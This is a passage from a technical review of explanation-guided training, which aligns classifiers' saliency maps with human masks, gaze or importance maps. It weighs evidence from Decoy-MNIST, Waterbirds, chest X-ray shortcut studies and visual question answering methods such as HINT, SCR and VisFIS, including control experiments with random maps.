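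Salient-ImageNet is a set of ImageNet photographs with masks that mark the object and any misleading surroundings. Heo and colleagues used about 600 pictures from six classes and fine-tuned a ResNet-18. They measured relative core sensitivity, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when noise on the object harms accuracy more than noise on the surroundings. The gradient penalty raised this score by less than 5 points and lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. The combination raised the score by 17 points and lowered ordinary accuracy to 94.6%. Stronger noise on the surroundings reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with 0.8 points for the network trained with the combination.

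### Do the masks do the work?

If the gradient penalty works because of smoothness, some of the improvement might come from weight decay rather than the masks. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) reduced the share of training images with masks on a version of Decoy-MNIST with small corner patches. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay, but it fell quickly when they changed the amount of weight decay. They suspect that in many earlier experiments, weight decay either produced most of the improvement or was necessary for it.

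Their ordinary network had no weight decay, so the improvement they report for the gradient penalty, from 22.4% to 85.4% in the worst group, combines the effects of the penalty and of weight decay. Heo and colleagues' 46.2% has the same problem because they tuned the weight decay for the gradient penalty. Ross and colleagues' 2017 result does not, since they kept the weight decay fixed. To credit the human marks with an improvement, the networks being compared need the same weight decay.

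Ghitu and colleagues also propose a penalty that depends less on smoothness. They penalise the largest gradient they can find within a range of changes to the marked region, not just the gradient at the training picture. For our function *f*, a range of ½ around *x* = 0 includes the point where the slope is 1.5, so the penalty is no longer zero. If the slope is small throughout the range, the output can change only a little within it.

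The strictest version, which uses interval bounds, reached 94.7% accuracy in the worst group on Ghitu and colleagues' Decoy-MNIST without weight decay. Heo and colleagues' earlier combination reached 88.1%. Penalising a SmoothGrad map did no better than penalising the plain gradient (85.3%). On the plant leaves, the strictest version reached 82.3%, compared with 76.0% for the earlier combination. But its accuracy dropped rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers, so it may need careful tuning for each network.

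This version did need the masks, since its accuracy collapsed without them. Ghitu and colleagues also tested the new methods with damaged masks. Moving the masks away from the shortcut lowered accuracy, especially on a set of skin pictures with large patches. Enlarging them until they covered part of the object did the most harm, and shrinking them did very little. The misplaced masks are close to control maps, and the drop in accuracy indicates that the location of the marks matters for these methods. The masks cover only shortcuts that somebody has noticed, and a network that stops using one shortcut may rely more on another.

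### Steering one classifier towards the bird or the background

Experiments on bird photographs give much better evidence that the content of a target map can change behaviour. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) uses Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, so the labels "waterbird" and "water" apply to exactly the same training pictures.

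Rao and colleagues trained some networks to name the bird, with the area inside a box around the bird as the target, and others to name the background, with the area outside the box as the target. The two groups had the same pictures and effectively the same labels, so they differed mainly in the target region. Only 1% of the training pictures had boxes. Unlike Heo and colleagues, they selected the networks on validation pictures in which bird and background always matched, so no information about the test leaked into training.

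One of their losses, the energy loss, is minus the share of the map's positive values that falls inside the target region:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = -\,\frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,A^{+}_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^{+}_{hw}}$$

Here *M* is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and *A*⁺ is the saliency map without its negative values. The loss does not constrain which part of the region the network uses.

A network that answers "land" or "landbird" for a waterbird on land has followed the background, and one that answers "water" or "waterbird" has followed the bird. From the accuracies that Rao and colleagues list for each group, we can work out how often each network followed the bird:

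| Network and map used in the loss | Test pictures | No guidance | Guided to the bird | Guided to the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos network, input map | Waterbirds on land | 43.4% | 56.1% | 37.2% |
| | Landbirds on water | 37.2% | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| Standard ResNet-50, last-layer map | Waterbirds on land | 53.7% | 60.7% | 43.5% |
| | Landbirds on water | 39.6% | 56.1% | 40.6% |
| Standard ResNet-50, input map | Waterbirds on land | 53.7% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
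| | Landbirds on water | 39.6% | 42.4% | 49.3% |

A B-cos network calculates its output as a weighted sum of the input, with weights that depend on the picture, and its saliency map shows each pixel's contribution to that sum. In these networks, guidance moved the answers in the intended direction for both kinds of pictures. For waterbirds on land, results for the two target regions differed by about 19 points. A general effect such as smoothing cannot easily explain this, because it should not push the two groups of networks in opposite directions.

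Guiding the last-layer map of a standard ResNet-50 worked even better when the target was the bird. But when Rao and colleagues used its input map, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, the target region made no difference for waterbirds on land. For landbirds on water, the networks guided to the background classified images by the bird more often than those guided to the bird, but the results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. In similar experiments on other photographs, the input maps of standard networks were noisy and improved little, so the loss may have barely changed the map here.

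Accuracy on the worst group also improved less than Rao and colleagues report. They call waterbirds on land the worst group and report that the B-cos network's accuracy on them rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. But the network did worse on landbirds on water, both before and after guidance, and its accuracy there rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. Guidance weakened the network's reliance on the background but did not come close to removing it. In the 2026 comparison by Dembinsky and colleagues, losses on saliency maps likewise raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average.

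Saliency maps can change a lot on ordinary photographs with little effect on accuracy. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday scenes, adding boxes to just 25 training pictures raised the share of the map inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while the F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, fell by 0.3 points. The small drop could mean that the network stopped relying on objects' usual surroundings, which are still useful clues in the test pictures, but it is equally compatible with a change to the map alone.

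### Target maps from a vision-language model

Drawing masks by hand takes time, so Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, generated them with WeCLIP+, a model that links image regions with words. Given the prompt "digit", WeCLIP+ marked the matching region in each training image. They then trained a small convolutional network to match these maps. For the first 11 to 13 of 30 passes through the data, they trained the network only on where to look, then added the labels.

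| Training | Decoy-MNIST | ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.8% | 0.1% |
| Gradient penalty with marked regions | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Maps from WeCLIP+ | 96.2% | 64.9% |

On Decoy-MNIST with its grey patches, the automatic maps worked nearly as well as manual marks. ColoredMNIST is a harder test. Each digit has its own colour in training, and the test pictures reverse the assignment. The ordinary network's accuracy was 0.1%, so it relied almost entirely on colour. The gradient penalty did not help at all. When the colour is on the digit itself, a mask cannot mark it as irrelevant without also covering the shape.

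Yang and colleagues dealt with this by reducing the target for ColoredMNIST to a thin band along the digit's outline. The network then got about two thirds of the test digits right, a large change in behaviour. But the outline pixels also have a colour, so the map still can't specify that the network should use shape rather than colour. The training schedule was also unusual, and they report no run with shuffled or misplaced maps, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the outline.

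The method also requires knowing what the shortcut is. For Decoy-MNIST, the prompts specifying what WeCLIP+ should treat as background included "corner", "box" and "corner patch".

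## Chest X-ray classifiers trained with expert masks

A mask cannot remove the colour shortcut in ColoredMNIST, and chest X-rays may contain many similar cues. Hospitals use different machines and settings, so a network can often tell which hospital an X-ray came from. If most of the sick patients in the training data come from one hospital, the network can predict disease by recognising the hospital. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019, revised 2021), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues asked whether networks that still perform well when such a link between hospital and disease reverses also have saliency maps that highlight the anatomy a doctor would use. They initially assumed so, but found hardly any connection on real X-rays.

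### Three tasks in which the shortcut reverses

In the simplest task, each artificial picture contains one or two small crosses, and the network has to determine how many. In the training pictures, a box is in the bottom left corner when there is one cross and in the bottom right when there are two. In the test pictures, the corners are swapped. The masks mark the crosses.

The heart task is to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In training, 90% of the sick patients come from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH, and the test set reverses these proportions. The mask is a circle rather than an expert's outline. It excludes the edges of the picture because earlier networks trained on these collections had often responded to the patient's shoulder.

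In the pneumonia task, the shortcut is the camera view: whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. One view accounts for 90% of the pneumonia cases in training, and the opposite view accounts for 90% at test. The masks are boxes that experts drew around the signs of pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network that used only the hospital or the view would have an AUC of about 0.10 on the reversed test pictures.

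### Five ways to use a mask

Two of the methods penalise gradients outside the mask. One is the penalty from Ross and colleagues, known as RRR after their paper's title. The other comes from Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, who reported that it raised test accuracy by 1 to 3% in an earlier medical experiment. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\Big\| \frac{\partial\, |\hat y_0 - \hat y_1|}{\partial x} \odot (1-m) \Big\|_2$$

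where ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the two logits and the mask *m* is 1 inside the relevant region. A shift common to both logits cannot lower this penalty, and unlike the RRR penalty, it does not vanish when the network is undecided.

ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, uses no saliency map:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\big\| o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x) \big\|_2$$

Here *o* is the network's response in a late layer, and *x*_masked is a copy of the picture with the pixels outside the mask randomly reshuffled each time. The penalty is small if the network responds to the original and the copy in the same way.

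An adversarial version trains a second network to predict from these responses whether a picture was masked, and trains the classifier to make those predictions wrong. The last method trains on the shuffled copies and tests on intact pictures.

Viviano and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks with each method. To score a saliency map, they kept as many of its highest-ranked pixels as the mask contains, then divided the number of pixels in both regions by the number in at least one. A score of 1 means the regions are identical. They scored input gradients, occlusion maps and integrated gradients, which accumulate the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one.

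### Map overlap and accuracy side by side

In the task with crosses, the ordinary network relied on the box and got an AUC of 0. All five methods prevented this, and across training runs, higher overlap went with higher AUC. Even here, the networks trained on shuffled copies were an exception, because they solved the task although their maps still highlighted the box.

On the X-rays, the results were:

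| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap, integrated gradients | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap, input gradient | Pneumonia: overlap, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
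| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

In the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved the maps a lot but the AUC only slightly. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.93 when hospital and disease were unrelated in training, and the shortcut lowered this by 0.23. The two methods recovered only 0.03 and 0.04 of that loss, less than the typical variation between runs of the ordinary network. Training on shuffled copies gave the best average AUC, although its maps overlapped much less with the expert masks.

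The pneumonia results show more clearly that better classification and better saliency overlap don't always go together. The ordinary network scored 0.20, close to the score for using the X-ray view alone. ActDiff raised this to 0.68, not far below the 0.76 that an ordinary network reached without the shortcut, but the overlap between its integrated gradients and the expert masks fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the best overlap on the input gradient, but its networks did no better than guessing.

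GradMask's rise from 0.20 to 0.49 is also hard to interpret, because a network that had learned nothing would score 0.5. GradMask's overlap on occlusion maps was 0.08, the same as the ordinary network's. The improvement was therefore largest in the input gradient, the map its loss had trained.

We can conclude little about the RRR penalty from its poor results. In both X-ray tasks, the search for good settings selected the smallest weight in its range, 0.0001, so the penalty may have had almost no effect.

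### What ActDiff's gain depended on

ActDiff's penalty probably did not cause its improvement on pneumonia. When Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller penalty weights, the search selected one of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was still 0.71. They suspect that even tiny weights have a strong effect when the masks are small. But a penalty multiplied by 10⁻¹² should be negligible next to the task loss, so some other difference between the runs seems more likely to explain the improvement.

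The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was nearly 600 times lower for this network than for the ordinary one. This difference may not be the whole explanation, since the ordinary network's search could also have produced a low rate. The shuffled copies might also have affected the network through batch normalisation, which keeps running averages of the network's responses during training. Training an ordinary network with the same learning rate and the same stream of copies would help test both explanations.

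The gain also depended on the pictures used to choose the settings. In the main experiments, the shortcut was reversed in both the validation and test sets. Viviano and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same shortcut in the validation set as in the training set, and with all penalty weights set to 1. ActDiff then scored 0.33 on pneumonia, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary network. On the heart task, GradMask still scored 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary network. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend validating on pictures from a different environment, which is possible even if nobody knows what the shortcut is.

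This is still not evidence that a saliency map is a good guide to a model's behaviour. The overlap between the pneumonia networks' maps and the experts' boxes did not reflect whatever made the networks better.

### Shortcuts inside the mask, and shortcuts without a location

An expert's mask can only exclude features that lie outside it. The camera view changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, so a network can recognise the view from pixels inside the mask. Its saliency map would then look right even though the network was relying on the view.

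*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller et al., 2024) found a similar problem in photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the proportions of structures within the optic disc, not from the size of the disc alone. The researchers trained networks on pictures that showed only the disc. When they slightly enlarged the visible region for just one of the two classes, the AUC rose to 1.0, because the networks used the right part of the image but classified it by size.

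Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *Beyond Classification* (2026) lists scanner artefacts and acquisition protocols among the cues that medical networks exploit, and these can affect every pixel. Suppose that X-rays from one hospital are brighter by 0.1 everywhere, and that a network's score is ten times the average brightness. That hospital's X-rays then score 1 higher, and the input gradient is the same at every pixel. A gradient penalty could train the network to average only the pixels inside the mask. The saliency map would then lie entirely on the lungs, but the hospital's X-rays would still score 1 higher. ActDiff would not detect this shortcut at all, because shuffling the background leaves its average brightness unchanged.

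Real X-rays contain plenty of information outside the lungs. When Sourget and colleagues blacked out a box around the lungs in PadChest, networks trained on the remaining borders still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. A radiology resident shown pictures with the lungs removed found only 2 of 35 cases. The same kind of network scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on NIH pictures, so most of what it had learned was specific to PadChest. Sourget and colleagues also computed saliency maps, which highlighted some recognisable shortcuts, such as pacemakers, but they warn that a map of a single picture may miss a global cue like scanner noise.

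The opposite mismatch, in which a network behaves well but has a poor saliency map, can also occur. A convolutional filter that has learned a useful texture inside the mask also responds to similar textures outside it. Viviano and colleagues suggest this is one reason their networks' maps still highlighted the background after training had discouraged the networks from using it.

The overlap score may be too crude for the pneumonia task. If the boxes cover a tenth of the picture, choosing pixels at random would give an overlap of about 0.05, which is what the ordinary network's integrated gradients scored. All of the maps were poor, with or without ActDiff, and differences of a few hundredths may mean little. The training set also had only 2,696 pictures, and for some methods the AUC varied widely between runs.

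The study is good evidence against using map overlap to predict which network will work at another hospital, because high overlap did not guarantee a good AUC and some networks with low overlap had one. It is much weaker evidence on whether changing a map can change how a network decides, because several methods barely changed the maps and one penalty was practically switched off.

Viviano and colleagues also caution that they tested only small medical datasets with extreme reversals. In natural photographs, the object and the background are often easier to separate. On Waterbirds, guidance towards the bird or the background changed the answers of some networks. *SpurCon* (2026) reports that methods developed on natural images perform poorly on medical ones because the shortcuts differ. For the same reason, a failure on X-rays may not carry over to photographs of birds.

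### Later tests with gaze and lung masks

In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) replaced drawn masks with records of where people look. Five radiologists and three residents read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times each. Kittisut and colleagues blacked out the parts a reader had not looked at, trained networks to grade lung disease from these pictures, and retrained only the last layers on the intact X-rays. They tested the networks on 2,897 other X-rays, without masking.

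With gaze from all eight readers, the average F1 score rose by 7.5 points. On X-rays from other institutions, the AUC rose from 68.8% to 73.0% in one collection, but by a statistically insignificant 0.75 points in another. These tests measure behaviour, but Kittisut and colleagues trained only the last layers of the networks without gaze and all layers of the others. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of gaze from that of training more layers. A better comparison would use the same training schedule with masks made from gaze on a different X-ray.

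Of the eight readers, the one who helped most on pictures from the original hospital system helped least on both outside collections, which is another reason to test masks on data from elsewhere. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that, averaged over conditions, no network trained on lung-masked pictures beat the best one trained on whole pictures. But random splits of one dataset usually preserve its shortcuts, so a network that stops using them may score lower on such a test.

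The best evidence that a penalty on maps can change how X-ray networks behave comes from Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*. They penalised LRP relevance outside the lungs. In one experiment, they planted a geometric shape in the background of each training picture, with a different shape for each diagnosis (COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal). They then removed the shapes or swapped them between diagnoses. The average F1 scores were:

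| Training | Same shapes as in training | No shapes | Swapped shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| LRP penalty | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| Loss on Grad-CAM maps | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |

The network trained with the LRP penalty did not rely on the planted shapes at all, but a loss on Grad-CAM maps left the network highly dependent on them, so the choice of map mattered a great deal. Without planted shapes, the LRP penalty also raised the F1 score on X-rays from outside hospitals, from 0.546 to 0.773 for COVID-19 and from 0.566 to 0.738 for tuberculosis. However, a mask can exclude the planted shapes because they have a definite location outside the lungs. The experiment does not show how the penalty would deal with brightness or noise inside the lungs.

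Researchers still infer how a model reasons from its saliency maps. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) trained a model with radiologists' gaze and presents the model's heatmaps as a sign that its attention patterns align with "expert diagnostic reasoning". But as the glaucoma networks demonstrate, agreement on where to look cannot establish that a model reasons like an expert.

A plausible map also doesn't show a doctor that a particular diagnosis is right. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks in the ordinary way on NIH images and tested them on images from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. For each disease a network reported, they measured how strongly its map concentrated on the chest. They then calculated how well this measure separated correct reports from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5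 is chance. For the convolutional network, the results were 0.484 at NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence did better at all three sites (0.646, 0.607 and 0.685, respectively).

At NIH, among reports with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, while in Hanoi they were more often right. Adding the map to an error detector that Chapagai and colleagues had calibrated at NIH therefore made it worse in Hanoi. Much of the reversal probably came from a different mix of diseases, since the link between concentration and error was close to chance within single diseases at both sites. Their explanation for the weak link is that a confident false alarm also needs strong apparent evidence of disease, which usually lies in the chest.

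## Visual question answering with human, irrelevant and random maps

In visual question answering, a network receives a picture and a question, such as "What color are the bananas?", and chooses an answer from a list of a thousand or more. "Yellow" is usually right, so the network can often answer without the picture. The shortcut here lies in the question rather than the image. Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, try to remove it by aligning the network's saliency maps with human importance maps, and both raised accuracy considerably. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) added a control that is missing for the harmonizer by training the same networks towards irrelevant and random maps and comparing the answers.

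### A test in which the usual answer is usually wrong

These results come from VQA-CP (CP stands for "changing priors"), a test that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They took an existing dataset and grouped its questions by their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white". They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

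Guessing from the question therefore works poorly on VQA-CP. Always giving the most common training answer for a question's opening words gets 32.1% on the ordinary dataset and 8.8% on VQA-CP. A network given only the question drops from 43.0% to 16.0%. A 2016 competition winner that also uses the image drops from 59.7% to 36.3%.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) describe a side effect of this design in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. For a given question opening, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A method can therefore score better just by steering the network away from its usual answers. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their settings on the test set, which favours such methods even if nobody intends it. On some question types, Teney and colleagues beat the best published results with a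 method that draws its answers at random.

### HINT and SCR

Both methods fine-tune a network called UpDn. An object detector finds a few dozen boxes in the picture and describes each one with a list of numbers. UpDn weights the boxes according to the question, combines them and scores the possible answers. Its saliency map has one value per box, the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to that box's numbers.

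In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) used human maps for about 6% of the data. People made these maps by sharpening parts of a blurred picture until they could answer a question about it. A box's human score is the average value of the map inside the box, divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside. For example, averages of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside give a score of 0.75.

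HINT then compares the boxes in pairs. If *S* is the set of pairs that the network's map and the human map rank in opposite orders, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',r)\in S} \big|\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_{r}\big| + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where α_r is the network's value for box *r*. Unlike the harmonizer's loss, this one falls when all the gradients shrink. Dividing every α by ten divides the first term by ten, even if every pair stays in the wrong order.

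Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same loss to UpDn's attention weights instead of its gradients, accuracy stayed at 39.4%. They explain the difference with an occlusion test. The effect of hiding a box had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the box's gradient but only 0.10 with its attention weight, so the gradients were the more faithful map.

However, the gradients still barely resembled the human maps. On test pictures, their rank correlation with the human scores rose from 0.007 to 0.06. It is odd that such a small change in the maps came with a 7-point gain. In an image-captioning network, the same method raised the correlation more, from 0.008 to 0.17, but the captions' quality score rose only from 0.90 to 0.92.

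*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) introduces SCR, which loosens HINT's requirement and adds a second one. SCR starts with a set of boxes that probably contains the important object. Its first loss requires the correct answer to be at least as sensitive to some box in this set as to any box outside it. The second loss addresses a mistake that HINT does not. For example, when asked what a man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, although its map for that answer highlighted the banana he was holding. The second loss penalises wrong answers that score higher than the right one if they are more sensitive to the important box than the right answer is.

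SCR reached 49.2% with the human maps and 49.5% with boxes matched to people's written explanations. But it reached 48.5% with boxes that Wu and Mooney found by matching nouns from the question and the answer to the detector's labels. SCR therefore got nearly all of its gain without human maps, although these boxes overlapped considerably with the ones people had pointed to.

### The same training with irrelevant and random maps

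Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with three kinds of control maps. The irrelevant maps replaced each human score *s* with 1 − *s*, so the boxes people had ignored became the most important. The fixed random maps gave each box a random score and kept it. The variable random maps drew new scores on every pass through the data. All results are averages of five runs on VQA-CP:

| Maps used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy | HINT, training accuracy | SCR, training accuracy |
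|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Fixed random | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Variable random | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

Every kind of map gave a gain of 8 to 9 points over UpDn, and the kinds differed from each other by at most 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. This is the third possibility described at the start, in which the network's behaviour changes but not because of what the human maps contain. Someone who had seen only the first two rows would have credited the human maps with the whole gain.

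HINT's formula suggests how random maps can have an effect. A newly drawn random order differs from the network's order on about half of all pairs of boxes, so on average the loss is half the sum of all the differences in sensitivity between boxes. This average reaches zero only if the answer is equally sensitive to every box. With variable random maps, HINT is therefore a general penalty on uneven gradients.

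Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely. One pattern in that data is the link between a question's opening words and its usual answer, which is wrong in the test. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points in all of these runs. If the network had learned to use the picture better, its training accuracy should have risen, or at least not fallen so much.

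Results on the ordinary dataset, where answers that are common in training are also common at test time, support this explanation. UpDn's accuracy there fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with HINT and human maps. Accuracy on this dataset rose slightly in the original HINT experiments, but those used the whole training set for fine-tuning, not just the pictures with human maps.

### A penalty without maps

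If regularisation is enough, a loss that ignores the picture's regions should work as well. Shrestha and colleagues tried one that simply pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, a task loss that treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. *P* is the list of predicted scores, and *A* is the list of correct ones. With this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP, and its training accuracy fell less than with HINT or SCR.

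It is less clear *how* the penalty works. For an answer whose correct score is *t*, the loss is smallest at a predicted score of *t*/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, a network that minimised the loss perfectly would halve all its scores and keep the same top answer, so the gain must come from the way a real network falls short of this minimum. The accuracies fit the idea that the network loses the link between question and answer, but the experiment does not show the mechanism directly.

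Accuracy by type of question shows where the gains came from:

| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human maps | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, variable random maps | 67.1% | 13.9% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human explanations | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, variable random maps | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| Penalty without maps | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

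Almost all of the improvement is on yes/no questions, where UpDn had scored below 50%. The more common answer to these questions is "no" in the training set and "yes" in the test set. Counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, hardly improved.

A saliency map may not show whether a network relies on the picture to answer a question. Suppose *v* is +1 if the picture supports "yes" and −1 if it doesn't, and the network answers "yes" whenever *v* + *q* is above zero, where *q* depends only on the question's opening words. After training on mostly "no" answers, *q* might be −2, and the network always answers "no". With *q* = −0.5 it follows the picture. With *q* = 2 it always answers "yes", which scores just as well as following the picture if every correct answer in the test is "yes". A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that the network follows the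 picture. A saliency map of the picture doesn't show this either, because the derivative of *v* + *q* with respect to *v* is 1 in all three cases.

Human maps do seem to have changed which questions the networks got right, though they hardly changed how many. On "other" questions, SCR was 2.9 points more accurate with human explanations than with variable random maps, and on yes/no questions it was 4.4 points less accurate. These differences almost cancel in the overall score. With HINT, networks trained on human maps and networks trained on control maps were both right or both wrong on 90–92% of the questions, compared with 94–97% for networks trained on different control maps.

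### How many correct answers were grounded

An answer is grounded if it depends on the part of the picture relevant to the question. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the box with the largest gradient was among the three that people had ranked highest. With human maps, 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's met this criterion, both higher than with control maps. Choosing one of 36 boxes at random, the number in SCR, would succeed about 8% of the time.

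Rank correlation with the human maps measures plausibility, not whether the answer would change if the box were removed. But it does show that neither method came close to doing what it was designed to do. HINT's correlation was only 0.10 in these runs, and SCR's was higher after training on irrelevant boxes (0.06) than on relevant ones (0.03).

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the gains on VQA-CP did not require human maps, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the model's maps came to match their targets. On Waterbirds, where guidance changed some networks' maps a lot, targets on the bird and targets on the background shifted the answers in opposite directions.

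### Four objectives instead of one

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism and looked for a method that would pass the random-map control. They combined the task loss with four objectives, each of which uses human scores to divide the boxes into important and unimportant ones or to rank them:

| Objective | Boxes the network receives | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|
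| Sufficiency | Only the important ones | The correct answer |
| Uncertainty | Only the unimportant ones | Equal probabilities for all answers |
| Invariance | All | Gradients near zero on unimportant boxes |
| Alignment | All | Gradients proportional to the human scores |

To hide a box, they replaced all its numbers with −1. Only the last two objectives involve a saliency map, while the first two train the network directly on altered inputs. (The 2026 comparison by Dembinsky and colleagues covers similar objectives for image classifiers.)

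They also made the test fairer. For each type of question, they put 80% of every answer group on one side of the split and 20% on the other, so no answer disappeared completely, and they chose all settings on data that resembled the training set. They used three datasets: CLEVR-XAI, with computer-generated scenes and exact masks, GQA, with questions generated from annotated photographs, and VQA-HAT, with the human maps that HINT had used. For VQA-HAT, the accuracies cover only the harder "other" questions. Accuracy on test data with shifted answer frequencies was:

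| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Hiding random boxes, newly drawn each time | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS, human maps | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random maps | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

The large gains of HINT and SCR disappeared on these tests, as one would expect if they had depended on the peculiarities of VQA-CP. VisFIS improved on all three datasets with human maps but was worse than ordinary training with random ones, so in this case the content of the maps mattered.

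Random maps are a harsh control for this method, however. The random scores stay fixed, so the sufficiency objective always hides the same boxes while still training the network to give the correct answer. If the banana is always hidden, the network can only learn to guess. In an appendix, *VisFIS* (2022) randomised one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random sufficiency maps, 39.6% with random alignment maps and 41.9% with random uncertainty maps, but did not fall with random invariance maps (44.2%). VisFIS beat a milder control, the network trained on newly drawn random boxes, by 4.7 points.

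The size of the gain also depends on how the data is split. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS improved on ordinary training by 7 points in the main experiment, but by only 2.4 to 3.4 points with three other splits of the same data.

More surprisingly, the most accurate network, trained with all four objectives, had less human-like maps than the network given ordinary training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the rank correlation between the networks' maps and the human ones was 28.8 after ordinary training, 37.2 with the alignment objective alone and 22.7 with all four objectives. Any contribution from the human maps therefore did not come from making the network's maps look more human overall.

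### Plausible maps, faithful maps and correct answers

Ying and colleagues then tested whether plausible maps at least accompany correct answers. Across networks, the correlation between plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, and not clearly different from zero. They therefore sorted 4 million individual predictions on CLEVR-XAI by how faithful each map was, which they measured with removal tests that revealed or hid the boxes the map ranked highest.

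Among predictions with the most faithful maps, accuracy rose with plausibility, from about 12.5% when the map disagreed as much as possible with the human one to about 90% when it agreed perfectly. Among predictions with unfaithful maps, plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy. We should expect this if the network needs the right object to answer correctly, because a map then helps us predict the network's success only if it shows which object the network used.

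Ying and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. An easy question about a large, isolated object might produce both a plausible map and a correct answer. Still, they conclude that a plausible map alone should not count as evidence of sound reasoning.

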